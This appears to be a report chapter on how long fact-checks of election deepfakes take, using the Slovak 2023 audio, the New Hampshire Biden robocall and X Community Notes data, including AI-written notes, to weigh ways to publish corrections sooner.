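A finding prevents the most harm if it comes out while the recording is still spreading, and it can inform people's votes only if it comes out before they vote. The finding on the Weil clip took 43 hours. That delay had five parts, each with a different cause.

| Part of the lag | Weil clip | What filled the time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 12 hours | The clip circulated in a closed group until the nurse sent it in |
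| Assigning | 4 hours | The editor waited for more tips |
| Testing | 21 hours | A reporter looked for the source, and an expert analysed the voice overnight |
| Writing and approving | 6 hours | Editors agreed on the wording, and colleagues explained, translated and reviewed it |
| Publishing | Minutes for the article, 19 more hours for the first label | Platforms and their partners had to attach the finding to posts |

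More staff would help most with assigning, writing and approving, where people mainly wait for colleagues. An editor on duty with authority to act on a single tip could have saved the four hours. A second person could have drafted the article while the expert worked. Testing is harder to speed up because much of it is waiting for an outside expert. An agreement with experts in several time zones would probably help more than a third reporter. Staff can do least to speed up the noticing stage.

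If the editor had assigned the clip at nine on Friday morning, the expert had replied by five that afternoon, and approval had taken three hours, the article would have appeared at eight that evening, after 23 hours instead of 43. More than half of those 23 hours would still have passed before the nurse sent her message.

### The Slovak recording, hour by hour

Two days before Slovakia voted on Saturday 30 September 2023, a video appeared that played a faked phone conversation over still photographs for two minutes and 13 seconds. One voice sounded like Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the other like Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N. They seemed to discuss buying votes from the Roma minority and rewarding Tódová for her help.

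The press freedom group IPI reconstructed the day with the German newspaper taz. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, added the fact-checkers' side of it. Together they give this sequence for Thursday 28 September:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:04 | Someone creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, posts it on Telegram |
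| 15:05 | Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posts it on Facebook |
| About 15:20 | A Facebook user sends Tódová the link |
| 15:45 | AFP, a French news agency that checks posts for Meta, begins work |
| 15:58 | Denník N posts that the video is a hoax |
| 16:41 | Police warn of manipulated videos and recordings |
| 21:51 | AFP publishes its analysis |
| 22:47 | Denník N publishes a longer rebuttal with a statement from the interior ministry |

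AFP published its finding 9 hours and 46 minutes after the Telegram post, and more than a day before election day began. Noticing and assigning took 3 hours and 40 minutes, and testing, writing and publishing took just over six hours. Because AFP was checking Facebook, the delay can also be counted from Marček's post, which makes it 6 hours and 46 minutes. Denník N's denial appeared 53 minutes after that post.

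AFP learned of the posts from contacts among experts, not from Meta. Its fact-checker, Robert Barca, told Kőváry Sólymos that the clip spread mainly through personal accounts, most of which Meta's search tool, CrowdTangle, did not cover. In the last week of September the tool found only 47 posts with the relevant keywords, 20 of them about the clip. A larger team using CrowdTangle would still have missed most of the clip's spread.

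Barca knew of no affordable and reliable method for detecting AI audio, which is still a problem for checkers. He asked experts in technology, platforms and hybrid threats for their opinions, then pointed to specific moments in the recording where the intonation and melody were unnatural. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) quoted AFP as saying that no tool could detect AI content with absolute certainty, but that the recording contained anomalies and the voices were not natural. AFP could publish the same evening because it accepted this uncertainty.

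AFP then marked individual posts as false in Meta's system and attached a link to its article. Facebook labelled the clip that day. Accounts differ on whether Meta also removed copies. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) reports that Meta had begun blocking posts by late evening, but WIRED's *Slovakia’s Election Deepfakes Show AI Is a Danger to Democracy* (2023) found the labelled recording still visible on Facebook after the vote. A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company labels such posts and shows them to fewer people. At the time, Meta's rules against manipulated media covered only videos altered to change a person's words, so they did not cover a fake voice over a photograph.

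The Dial reports that Slovakia's media regulator contacted Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube and TikTok about three hours after the clip appeared, and that TikTok responded first, in the early afternoon. This is hard to reconcile with IPI's timeline, in which the clip reached TikTok at about 4 p.m. Nobody removed or labelled the clip on Telegram.

Barca's figures for the clip's reach are more than 100,000 on Facebook and at least 30,000 on Instagram. The Dial reports the Facebook figure as people, but Kőváry Sólymos reports it as views, which is the safer reading because one person can play a clip twice. Marček's posts accounted for about 50,000 of those views, and Harabin's Telegram post had more than 13,000. People also forwarded the clip by chain email, with a transcript. No count includes these emails, so the true reach was larger than these figures by an unknown amount.

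### Whether the clip appeared before the silence

Slovakia bans campaigning and much election coverage in the last two days before a vote. Accounts of the case differ on when this silence began in 2023, and in some the clip appeared just before or just as it started.

Národná rada Slovenskej republiky's *Zákon z 29. mája 2014 o volebnej kampani* (2014), the Slovak law on election campaigns, ends campaigning 48 hours before election day. For a Saturday election, the silence therefore starts at midnight between Wednesday and Thursday. Slovak public radio announced the same time in Bednárik's notice, *Moratorium begins today at midnight*. The Slovak Spectator's *New rule* (2016) reported that the media could keep publishing until seven on Thursday morning in an earlier election. IPI places the start at about the time a Russian news agency carried the Russian foreign intelligence chief's attack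 on the election, which was 10:43. Harabin posted the clip at 12:05, after all of these times and therefore during the silence.

The "48-hour" silence also lasted almost 71 hours, from midnight on Wednesday until 10.45 p.m. on Saturday, because the media ban continues until voting ends. TASR's *Election Moratorium Extended Again, until 10.45 p.m* (2023) reports that officials extended it on Saturday evening after a voter collapsed and died at a polling station.

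How the silence affected fact-checking is less clear than most accounts suggest. The Dial writes that neither the media nor the government could publish specific statements about the clip. Yet Denník N called it a hoax within the hour, and AFP published an analysis that named the people in it. Bloomberg Law's *Trolls in Slovakian Election Tap AI Deepfakes to Spread Disinfo* (2023) described the fake conversation on Friday, also before the vote. Šimečka dismissed the clip on X as nonsense. Bednárik's notice had said that unpaid social media posts by parties and candidates did not count as campaigning.

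The law's text, as it stood in spring 2022, suggests why people online could respond. It forbids radio, television, printed publications and news agencies to publish information for or against a candidate, with fines of €1,000 to €10,000 for publishers and agencies, but it exempts broadcasting over the internet. It is debatable how far that exemption protects a newspaper's website or a news agency's fact-checking page, so a cautious editor might have published nothing, and the police did choose vague wording. The people most likely to miss the correction were therefore those who had heard the clip from a relative or a chain email and who got their news from television. WIRED's description, that the silence made the clip difficult to debunk widely, fits the evidence better than The Dial's.

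A day before the silence began, Meta had alerted another Slovak fact-checking organisation, Demagog, to a recording in which Šimečka seemed to propose doubling the price of beer. WIRED reports that the team had never checked an AI-generated post before. They traced the clip to an anonymous Instagram account, called experts and ran it through a classifier from ElevenLabs. After a few hours they were confident enough to have Facebook label it as altered. Sybera (2023) reports in *Digital propaganda revolution dominates Slovak election campaign* that Šimečka also responded with a video of himself.

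Demagog's check was quick because Meta had already spotted the clip. Ján Hargaš, who dealt with disinformation for Progressive Slovakia, told IPI that the damage takes a few hours and the reaction takes days. His complaint fits Telegram better than Facebook, where both clips had labels within hours of a fact-checker starting work.

### The New Hampshire robocall

A forensic finding can take weeks, but an official denial can come the next day. On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democratic voters received a recorded call in a voice like President Biden's, telling them to save their vote for November. *Forfeiture Order* (2024), in which the US communications regulator, the FCC, fined the organiser, political consultant Steve Kramer, records that he emailed a script to the magician Paul Carpenter at 8:57 on Saturday morning and that Carpenter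 returned two versions of the audio at 10:13. A calling company, instructed to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening, had made 9,581 calls by 7:12.

The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party, who was organising a write-in campaign for Biden. The former chair sent the state a complaint at 9:11 on Monday morning. The same day, the White House press secretary said that the president had not recorded the message, and the state attorney general issued a warning. The warning, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Department of Justice, 2024), said that the voice "appears to be artificially generated based on initial indications" and told voters to disregard the message.

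Finding out who was responsible took much longer. On 6 February, two weeks after the primary, investigators traced the calls to a Texas company, Life Corporation, but still could not confirm press reports that the voice was made with ElevenLabs software, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). Carpenter identified Kramer in NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024) on 23 February. Two days later, 33 days after the vote, Kramer admitted commissioning the call, according to Axios' *Democratic operative says he's behind fake Biden robocall* (2024).

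Voters could protect themselves without knowing whether the voice was genuine. Much of the attorney general's warning would have been right either way, because it corrected the message's false suggestion by explaining that voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. The White House denial came from an interested party, but one with nothing obvious to gain from disowning a request to stay at home, and the owner of the displayed number independently denied making the calls. Šimečka's denial carried less weight on its own, since any politician caught buying votes on a real recording would deny it too.

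Unlike the Slovak clip, the robocall reached nearly all its listeners within an hour, so no warning could have come first. The Monday statements could only correct a belief people already held, while AFP's label could also warn people before they heard the Slovak clip.

### How much a correction can still reach

A simple model illustrates how much each hour of delay matters. Suppose half of a clip's remaining views occur every six hours. The share still to come after *t* hours is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/6. After three hours, the time India now gives platforms to remove some content, 71% of views remain. After 15 hours, 18% remain, and after 24 hours, 6%.

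The six-hour half-life, the time in which half of a clip's remaining views occur, is an assumption. Views decline at very different speeds for different clips, so the next table also shows results for half-lives of two hours and one day.

| Correction appears after | 2-hour half-life | 6-hour half-life | 24-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 35% | 71% | 92% |
| 10 hours | 3% | 31% | 75% |
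| 15 hours | Under 1% | 18% | 65% |
| 24 hours | Under 1% | 6% | 50% |
| 43 hours | Under 1% | Under 1% | 29% |

At the middle speed, with views halving every six hours, AFP's lag of almost ten hours would leave about a third of the views to come. The Weil finding would have come after more than 99% of them. Even a newsroom that checked the clip instantly would have missed three quarters of the views, because they would have happened in the 12 hours before the nurse sent it. Ordinary fact-checks are slower. On the Indian tiplines in 2021 they typically took two to three days, which would leave almost no views to come at the middle speed, and less than a quarter even if views halved only once a day.

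The half-life therefore matters more than any other number in the model, and it is hard to know while a clip is spreading. The published totals for the Slovak clip are final counts, which give no half-life, but they do show that the model misses surges in views when someone with a larger audience shares a clip. Harabin's post drew about 13,000 views on Telegram, and Marček's posts three hours later drew about 50,000 on Facebook, so a correction at two in the afternoon would have come before most of the recorded views. An editor should not drop a clip as old just because its first post is no longer drawing many views.

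A correction can affect the vote only before polls close. If a clip appears 12 hours before the close and its hourly views halve every six hours, three quarters of its total views happen before the close. A correction published ten hours after the clip appears can affect only the views in the last two hours, about 6% of the total. If the clip appears 24 hours before the close, the same correction can affect 25%.

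Someone who sees a clip after a correction is published won't necessarily see the correction. The label has to be on the copy that person sees, and X's crowd notes often appear later than a fact-checker's own article. The percentages are therefore upper limits on how many false impressions a correction could prevent. However, the model does not count the benefit of reaching people who have already heard a clip, which is all the New Hampshire warning could do.

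### Whether the clip changed the Slovak result

Robert Fico's party, Smer, which opposed military aid to Ukraine, won with 22.9% of the vote, ahead of Progressive Slovakia with just under 18%. Within days the foreign press was asking whether this was the first election decided by a deepfake. The Dial's subheading says that an altered video "swung" it, although the article says nobody can measure how much the recording influenced the outcome.

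In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that the story overlooks most of what made Fico's message popular. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the election, and trust in the media was at a historic low. Many Slovaks felt a long-standing cultural tie to Russia, while support for Ukraine was weakening because of energy costs and the arrival of refugees. Pro-Kremlin websites had been targeting this audience since at least 2010.

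Much of the suspicion rested on exit polls, in which Šimečka had appeared to lead. De Nadal and Jančárik suggest that distrustful Fico supporters refused to answer pollsters. The exit polls could also have picked up any votes the clip changed, because Slovak law allows pollsters to question voters on election day only after they have left the polling station. A gap between the exit poll and the count is therefore evidence of a polling error, not of a late swing.

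The five-point gap between the two parties is another reason to doubt that the clip decided the election. To produce that gap by moving people straight from Progressive Slovakia to Smer, the clip had to move about 2.5% of voters, or roughly 74,000 of about three million. Its recorded views on Facebook, Instagram and Telegram come to about 143,000. Even if every view came from a different person, about half of that audience would have had to be Šimečka voters who switched to his main opponent because of the clip. The available forecasts also give no sign of a late upset. On the eve of the vote, Russian state television cited sociologists who expected 18% to 25% for Smer and 15% to 20% for Progressive Slovakia, and both results fell inside those ranges. The ranges are wide and come from a partisan broadcaster, so they are weaker evidence than the vote arithmetic.

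None of this shows that the clip had no effect. De Nadal and Jančárik stress that the reach of material in closed messaging apps is unknown, and that politicians who shared the clip gave it an audience and some credibility. Their evidence on distrust suggests that voters who already believed that elites rig elections were likely to choose Fico anyway, but were also the most ready to believe the recording. The clip might have kept some of Šimečka's less committed supporters at home, or moved them to smaller parties. We can't observe what would have happened without it, and nobody surveyed the same voters before and after they heard it.

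The recording may have affected trust more than votes. Kőváry Sólymos cites a survey in which up to 54% of Slovak voters feared election fraud, and Smer was among the parties that used the subject in their campaigns. A recording about rigging would have been most useful to a losing side that wanted to dispute the count. But the side it favoured won, so nobody learned how much damage it could do in a contested result.

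### Ways to publish sooner

A network can say something useful before it has a verdict, but each way of doing so carries a different risk of error.

The quickest option is a provisional notice that a recording is unverified, which an editor can publish within an hour of receiving a clip. If hourly views halve every six hours, publishing a notice after one hour instead of a finding after ten would cover an additional 58% of the clip's total views. But the notice can discredit genuine recordings, because many readers will take "unverified" to mean "fake", and the politician in the recording will encourage them to. If the clip is confirmed as real only after the vote, the network will have helped to suppress true information.

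An editor deciding whether to publish a notice before the checks are finished can start by estimating the chance that the clip is fake. Suppose she thinks that casting doubt on a genuine recording does twice as much harm per view as leaving a fake without a notice. At an 80% chance, the notice prevents 0.8 units of harm per view on average and causes 0.4, so she should publish. At 60%, it prevents 0.6 and causes 0.8, so she should wait. The break-even point is two thirds. Her estimate will be rough, but writing it down makes it harder to apply different standards to candidates she likes and dislikes. The notice should state what the team has checked so far and when it will report again.

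A denial with evidence can be nearly as quick. Denník N could speak from direct knowledge, because its own journalist was one of the two supposed speakers. But the person denying a recording may be lying, and a newsroom that repeats the denial as a finding then spreads the lie. Demagog's project manager, Veronika Hincová Frankovská, told WIRED that a fact-check can't rest only on what politicians say. It is better to report who denied the recording and add whatever anyone can confirm, such as where the two people were that day. The strongest facts hold whether or not the voice is real, like New Hampshire's reminder about voting in November, but there may be none for a recording of a private conversation.

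Officials and fact-checkers can also warn people before any particular clip appears. This avoids the risk of mislabelling a recording, but a warning that is too general encourages voters to dismiss everything. The Slovak police told people to beware of AI-generated videos and recordings without saying which ones, so listeners could have applied the advice to a genuine scandal. WIRED describes the result in Poland, where X users suggested that videos of a huge opposition march in Warsaw were AI-altered. A narrower warning does less harm. For example, an election office can say that it never gives voting instructions by recorded call and publish a number for reporting such calls. New Hampshire's notice came after the calls, but it gathered tips as well as warning people, by asking recipients to email the time, origin and content of the calls.

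The last option is an explicit exemption from campaign silence for corrections. In Slovakia it would let television and radio report, by name, that a recording is probably fake. Without it, a false clip can spread on social media while the outlets with the largest older audiences hesitate to correct it. The difficulty is deciding who may use the exemption. A party could present an attack on an opponent as a fact-check, and a broadcaster's honest mistake on the eve of a vote would leave the candidate little time to reply. Legislators could limit the exemption to recordings that are already circulating, require the broadcaster to publish its evidence, and give the people in the recording a right of reply on the same programme. If someone wrongly called a genuine recording fake, the mistake would still be hard to correct before the vote.

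## Attaching the correction to the post

In the Weil case, the first label appeared on a copy of the clip 19 hours after the finding was published. Networks have four ways to get a finding to the people who saw the fake.

| Route | Who delivers the correction | Who sees it | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checker's label | A partner organisation, through Meta's system | Anyone who comes across a labelled copy | Finding the copies |
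| Crowd note | Users who write and rate it | Anyone who sees the post after approval | Agreement among raters |
| Tipline reply | The fact-checker's staff or software | The person who asked | The check itself |
| Message in a closed group | A member who forwards the finding | The group | Finding a willing member |

A label can go on a post within minutes of a finding, as it did for many copies of the Slovak recording, but it has to wait for that finding. A crowd note can appear before any professional check. Tipline replies reach only the people who asked, and only four people asked about the Weil clip. If someone forwards the reply in a closed group, nobody outside the group can count how often.

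Researchers can study crowd notes more closely than any other way of attaching a correction, because X publishes every note and rating. The notes have also become more important since Meta ended its fact-checking partnerships in the United States.

### How a Community Note becomes visible

Community Notes began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021. X first showed notes to all American users in October 2022 and to the rest of the world that December. Contributors need six months' history on X and a verified phone number. They start by rating other people's notes, and can write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the final verdicts. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) warns that this requirement may encourage people to rate as they expect the majority to.

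Each note starts with the status "needs more ratings". Contributors mark it helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0), and X's software fits a model to all the ratings:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The software infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings. In practice, these viewpoints range roughly from the political left to the right. X shows a note if its helpfulness score passes a threshold.

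For example, suppose the baseline is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. Note A averages 0.8 from both sides, so its helpfulness is 0.4 and its slant is zero. Note B averages 1.0 from the left and 0.2 from the right, so its helpfulness is 0.2 and its slant is −0.4. If nine in ten of B's raters are on the left, its plain average is 0.92 and it would beat A in a simple vote, but the model still gives A twice the helpfulness score.

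This makes it hard for one political camp to push through a note by turning up in large numbers. The notes that appear are usually good. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes for X's owner, but the study they cite was independent.

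The rule delays notes because each one needs ratings from both sides. The software also pulls every score towards zero, so a good note stays hidden until it has enough ratings to outweigh the pull, which in practice means about ten. Even dozens of mostly favourable ratings may not be enough. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank, Purnell (2026) explains that X holds back notes whose support comes mostly from one side. A note's status becomes final after two weeks.

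### Synthetic media in Community Notes

*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest study of images and videos in the system. Its dataset, CONVEX, contains notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that called a post misleading and mentioned an image or video, along with the posts. It pairs 66,135 notes with image posts and 86,131 with video posts.

To label so many items, the team first searched each note for phrases such as "photoshopped" or "AI-generated". Then Gemma 3, a Google model that can read images, classified each item using the post, the media and the note. If the two labels disagreed, the model classified the item again with the keyword label as a hint, and the team kept the majority label of the three. The team checked 600 items by hand and agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

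| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

These proportions cover only posts on X that attracted a note. The labels also depend heavily on what the note's writer believed. Fakes that nobody recognised are missing, and a genuine video that someone wrongly called AI-generated may count as synthetic.

Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies together put it in the top 1% for its month and type of media. AI images were 1.56 times as common among viral image posts as among all image posts in the dataset, and the same ratio for AI videos was 1.25. Miscaptioned media was slightly less common among viral posts than in the dataset as a whole, with ratios of 0.91 for images and 0.97 for videos. AI posts tended to draw likes, whereas miscaptioned posts drew relatively more replies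 and reposts. This fits the British finding that many widely seen AI items had little potential for harm.

Writers took longer to respond to AI-generated videos, with a median of 11.3 hours from posting to first note, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned videos. Once a video had a note, though, the probability that at least one note would reach a verdict was higher for AI-generated videos (0.362) than for miscaptioned ones (0.295).

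A verdict can be "not helpful", in which case X shows no note. But the helpful share was also higher for AI videos, at 81.4% against 71.1%, so they probably got visible notes more often. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI clips still contain recognisable flaws and that writers increasingly cite detection tools, which gives raters something concrete to agree on. These advantages may not last.

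They ran three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images, half AI-generated and half real but miscaptioned. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share of AI images that the detector RINE caught fell from 75% to 39%. Gemma 3 did better, but its share still fell from 82% to 62%. False alarms changed little, so the newer images were harder to catch. The true decline may be worse, since the test included only fakes that somebody on X had already spotted.

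Many notes nevertheless cite a chatbot as evidence. Among notes on AI images, 60.6% mentioned AI in general or a particular model, and some linked to an answer from Grok or ChatGPT. A volunteer who accepts such a link as proof may be relying on a tool that misses about half of the AI images.

### From a first note to a visible one

The 11.3 hours end when someone proposes a note, which only contributors can see until it is rated helpful. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, found that notes rated helpful took a median of 6.2 hours to reach that status. Adding the two medians gives roughly 17 hours for an AI video. For all kinds of post, the median time from posting to the first helpful note was 15.3 hours, and the average was 65.7 hours because some notes arrived very late. Those figures cover only notes rated helpful that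 were written from January 2023 to May 2025.

Most notes are never published. Chrysidis and colleagues cite the same study as finding that about 11.5% of notes are published, but its detailed results show that 11.5% reached any verdict, helpful or not, so the published share is smaller. This agrees with a study reported by Fortune (2025), which found that more than 90% of notes are never published. Purnell later put the share of human-written notes that X showed at 8.9%, and at only 5.7% for those about politics.

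The low rate matters most in elections, where raters are least likely to agree. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites an analysis by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election. Political disagreement is only part of the reason. Wack and colleagues asked 382 people to judge claims from about 2,250 vaccine-related posts with proposed notes. Claims that seemed harder to check were less likely to get a public note, probably because raters skipped them. A disputed recording of a private conversation is harder to judge than an absurd picture, so notes may appear mainly on the fakes that fool the fewest people.

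The system also depends on a small group of writers. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that the top tenth of writers had produced 58% of about 1.8 million notes, though authorship within any given month had become less concentrated since late 2023. Indicator reports that 30,000 to 40,000 people wrote at least one note in a typical month of 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. A country the size of Slovakia may have very few writers, and still fewer online the night before a vote.

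### Whether notes slow the spread

The first large study, *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023), compared posts from before and after notes became visible to the public. It found no evidence that notes reduced reposts or likes of misleading posts, and concluded that they probably came too late, after a post's most viral stage.

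In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a visible note. They compared each of these with posts that had the same early growth but whose proposed notes never appeared. In the 48 hours after it appeared, a note cut further reposts by 46.1%, likes by 44.1% and views by 13.5%. Over the post's whole life, the reductions were 11.6%, 13.3% and 5.5%.

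Dividing the whole-life figure by the later one gives the share of activity still to come when the note appeared. For reposts this is 11.6 ÷ 46.1, or 25%. The same calculation shows how quickly a note loses its value:

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
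| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | 2% |

The interval midpoints in the first three rows imply that reposts halve every six to eleven hours, so the six-hour half-life assumed for the Weil clip was, if anything, a little short.

The two studies mostly agree. If a sixth of misleading posts get a note, and each of those loses 11.6% of its reposts, total reposts of misleading posts fall by only about 2%, a drop that would be easy to miss in a comparison of the whole platform. Other results are harder to reconcile. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites one analysis in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and a later one by the same researchers that found no effect on engagement. It also cites a third in which accounts gained followers and likes after receiving a note.

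A late note can draw more attention to a post. Slaughter and colleagues found that when a note came after more than 47 hours, later views rose by 13.6% and replies by 27%, though likes and reposts fell. An editor with a late correction for a clip that is already losing viewers should therefore consider whether it will remind people of the fake. Notes reduced engagement most on posts where the note's writer had flagged altered media or misleading satire. This supports using notes on deepfakes, but the data predate most of today's convincing synthetic video.

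### Whether corrections change what people believe

Fewer reposts don't prove that fewer people believe a post, because some users may be embarrassed to share something with a correction under it. Slaughter and colleagues also point out that seeing a false claim can make people more likely to agree with it later, even if they doubted it at first.

In X's own experiment, people who saw a note were 25% to 34% less likely to like or repost the misleading post. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) summarises studies in which corrections and warning labels usually reduced both belief in misinformation and the intention to share it, though research on belief is less precise about the size of the effect. The effects were sometimes modest and may fade. In some of the studies, labels had less effect on Republicans than on Democrats.

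People can still accept corrections from the other political side. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025), warnings reduced false beliefs whatever the fact-checker's politics, and none backfired. Conservatives responded especially well to corrections from fact-checkers on the other side.

People trust a note that explains what is wrong with a post more than a flag that only shows fact-checkers have looked at it. Slaughter and colleagues found that notes reduced engagement more when they were written in simple language and when they were two or three sentences long. For the Weil clip, "An audio expert found that this voice is probably cloned, and the party denies the conversation" would probably work better than "Altered audio".

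Labels also affect unlabelled posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes the "implied truth effect", in which people who get used to seeing labels assume that an unlabelled post has passed a check. If only a small fraction of proposed notes appear, most false posts could gain a little credibility this way. Wrong labels lower trust in accurate material.

### Notes written by AI

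If notes work but come too late, one remedy is to write them faster. In September 2025 X admitted the first automated note writer. Anyone can build one, but it must first pass an entry test on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough must score well on a model that predicts whether raters will find a note factual and free of opinion. Once a writer passes, people rate its notes as they rate any others, and X tells raters that AI wrote them.

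X gives the writers candidate posts in four feeds, sorted by how many users have asked for a note or shown other signs of doubt. In June 2026 the smallest feed carried about 430 posts a day, and the median post was ten hours old when it appeared there. The largest carried about 24,400 a day, with a median age of three hours. A writer needs a good record with raters to get the large feed and a higher daily quota. A net approval rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

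X's own Community Writer, which runs on Grok models, is by far the largest AI note writer. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes X showed. When it and another writer both proposed a note on the same post, it did so first 60% of the time. The number of notes shown per day, including those written by people and by AI, rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

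Writing notes faster shortens only part of the delay. Purnell found that AI notes took a median of 6.0 hours to reach a verdict after submission and human notes took 6.3, a difference that could be chance. By early 2026 both had fallen to about five hours. If an AI writer finds a post when it is three hours old and raters need five more, the note appears after about eight hours, roughly half the earlier median of 15.3.

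Whether AI notes do better than human ones depends on the comparison. Purnell found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes between September 2025 and March 2026. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. The AI's rate was lower, at 13.07% against 18.02%. Part of the gap Purnell found may therefore come from the choice of posts, because AI writers work from posts that users have already questioned.

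Li and Bakker's AI note writer was also late, because at the time it received a post only after enough users had flagged it. On posts with both human and AI notes, two thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. In individual ratings, the AI notes did better than the human notes with raters on the left, in the centre and on the right, and the gain among centrists was about ten percentage points. Raters also thought the AI notes were more neutral and had better sources.

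The advantage was small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, which matter most here. AI writers do best when an authoritative source already exists. Purnell found that they frequently cite Reuters, the BBC and Snopes, so they still depend on professional journalists and fact-checkers. Nobody had written about the Weil clip before Saturday afternoon, so an AI writer would have had little to cite until then. Once the finding appeared, it could have drafted a sourced note in minutes. Automated writing can therefore save much of the time between a finding and its correction on X, but it would not have shortened the 21 hours of testing.

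### The load on human raters

Volunteers still have to rate every AI note. Purnell estimates that from September 2025 to March 2026 they spent 43,100 hours rating AI notes and 797,400 rating human ones, at a minute and a half per rating. Rating AI notes was more efficient, taking 304 ratings for each note shown, compared with 908 for human notes. But volunteers spent about 6,900 of the hours on AI notes marking them as unnecessary, often because the software had corrected a joke.

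The volume has since grown. All AI writers together submitted 8,109 notes in February 2026, a record at the time. In 28 days of June, X's Community Writer alone submitted notes on more than 38,000 posts, and about 9% of those posts got a visible note from it. The June notes had less time to collect ratings than Purnell's, which may explain part of the fall from 18%. The share would also fall if the number of proposed notes were growing faster than the number of people willing to rate them. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes have fewer than ten ratings.

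To save ratings, the Community Writer uses models to predict which notes people will approve. One model discards posts unlikely to get a helpful note, which removed 83% of the largest feed in June. Others reject weak drafts, and another deletes a published note if its first few ratings are poor, sometimes after only three. As a result, the writer used only 22% of all ratings. But predicted approval doesn't measure how much harm a note would prevent. A note on a cloned voice that few people can judge is unlikely to be approved, so the software may skip the post, just as human raters seem to skip difficult claims.

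Asking people to help write the notes has not solved the problem. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and contributors revise through ratings and suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examines all 19,146 versions written up to 5 May. The suggestions improved the notes, but X showed only 1.8% of the collaborative notes, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. The median collaborative note had five raters, and most people who rated a first version did not rate the next. Collaborative notes did reach posts that other notes had missed, since 76.5% of the posts had no other kind of note. But X's filters reject drafts that aren't in English, so the feature would not have helped with a recording in Slovak or Indonesian.

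A few automated accounts now write many of the notes readers see. An earlier count in Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5% to 10% of visible notes each day. By May 2026, according to Indicator, eight AI contributors were writing 50.3%. If one of the largest went offline or changed its models in the week of a vote, many posts would lose their quickest source of corrections, and human writers would have little time to make up the difference.

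## Adding people, money and automation

Even the automated note writers on X usually need a published check to cite, so a network falling behind has to finish more checks per day. It can share work with other newsrooms, recruit volunteers, pay for more staff, or have software do part of each check.

| Method | Main cost | Time to set up | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | A coordinator and a shared system | Weeks, if the newsrooms already work together | Members duplicate work, or all wait for the same experts |
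| Volunteers | Training and supervision | Years for a large group | Tips pile up in front of a few editors |
| More staff | Salaries | Weeks to hire, months to train | The funder leaves |
| Automation | Subscriptions and someone to run the tools | Days for a chatbot, months for software linked to an archive | Work piles up at the steps that software doesn't speed up |

To compare them, suppose a check needs four hours of staff time. A reporter spends one hour each on searching for the source and earlier reports, testing the file, reaching a judgement and making phone calls, and writing and editing.

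### Sharing checks between newsrooms

During India's 2024 general election, newsrooms in the Shakti collective could publish each other's finished fact-checks in their own languages without repeating the research. CekFakta works similarly. Its coordinator, Adi Marsiela, told IBTimes UK that others can republish CekFakta's debunks, and that fact-checkers have to share their findings because hoaxes travel faster than fact-checks.

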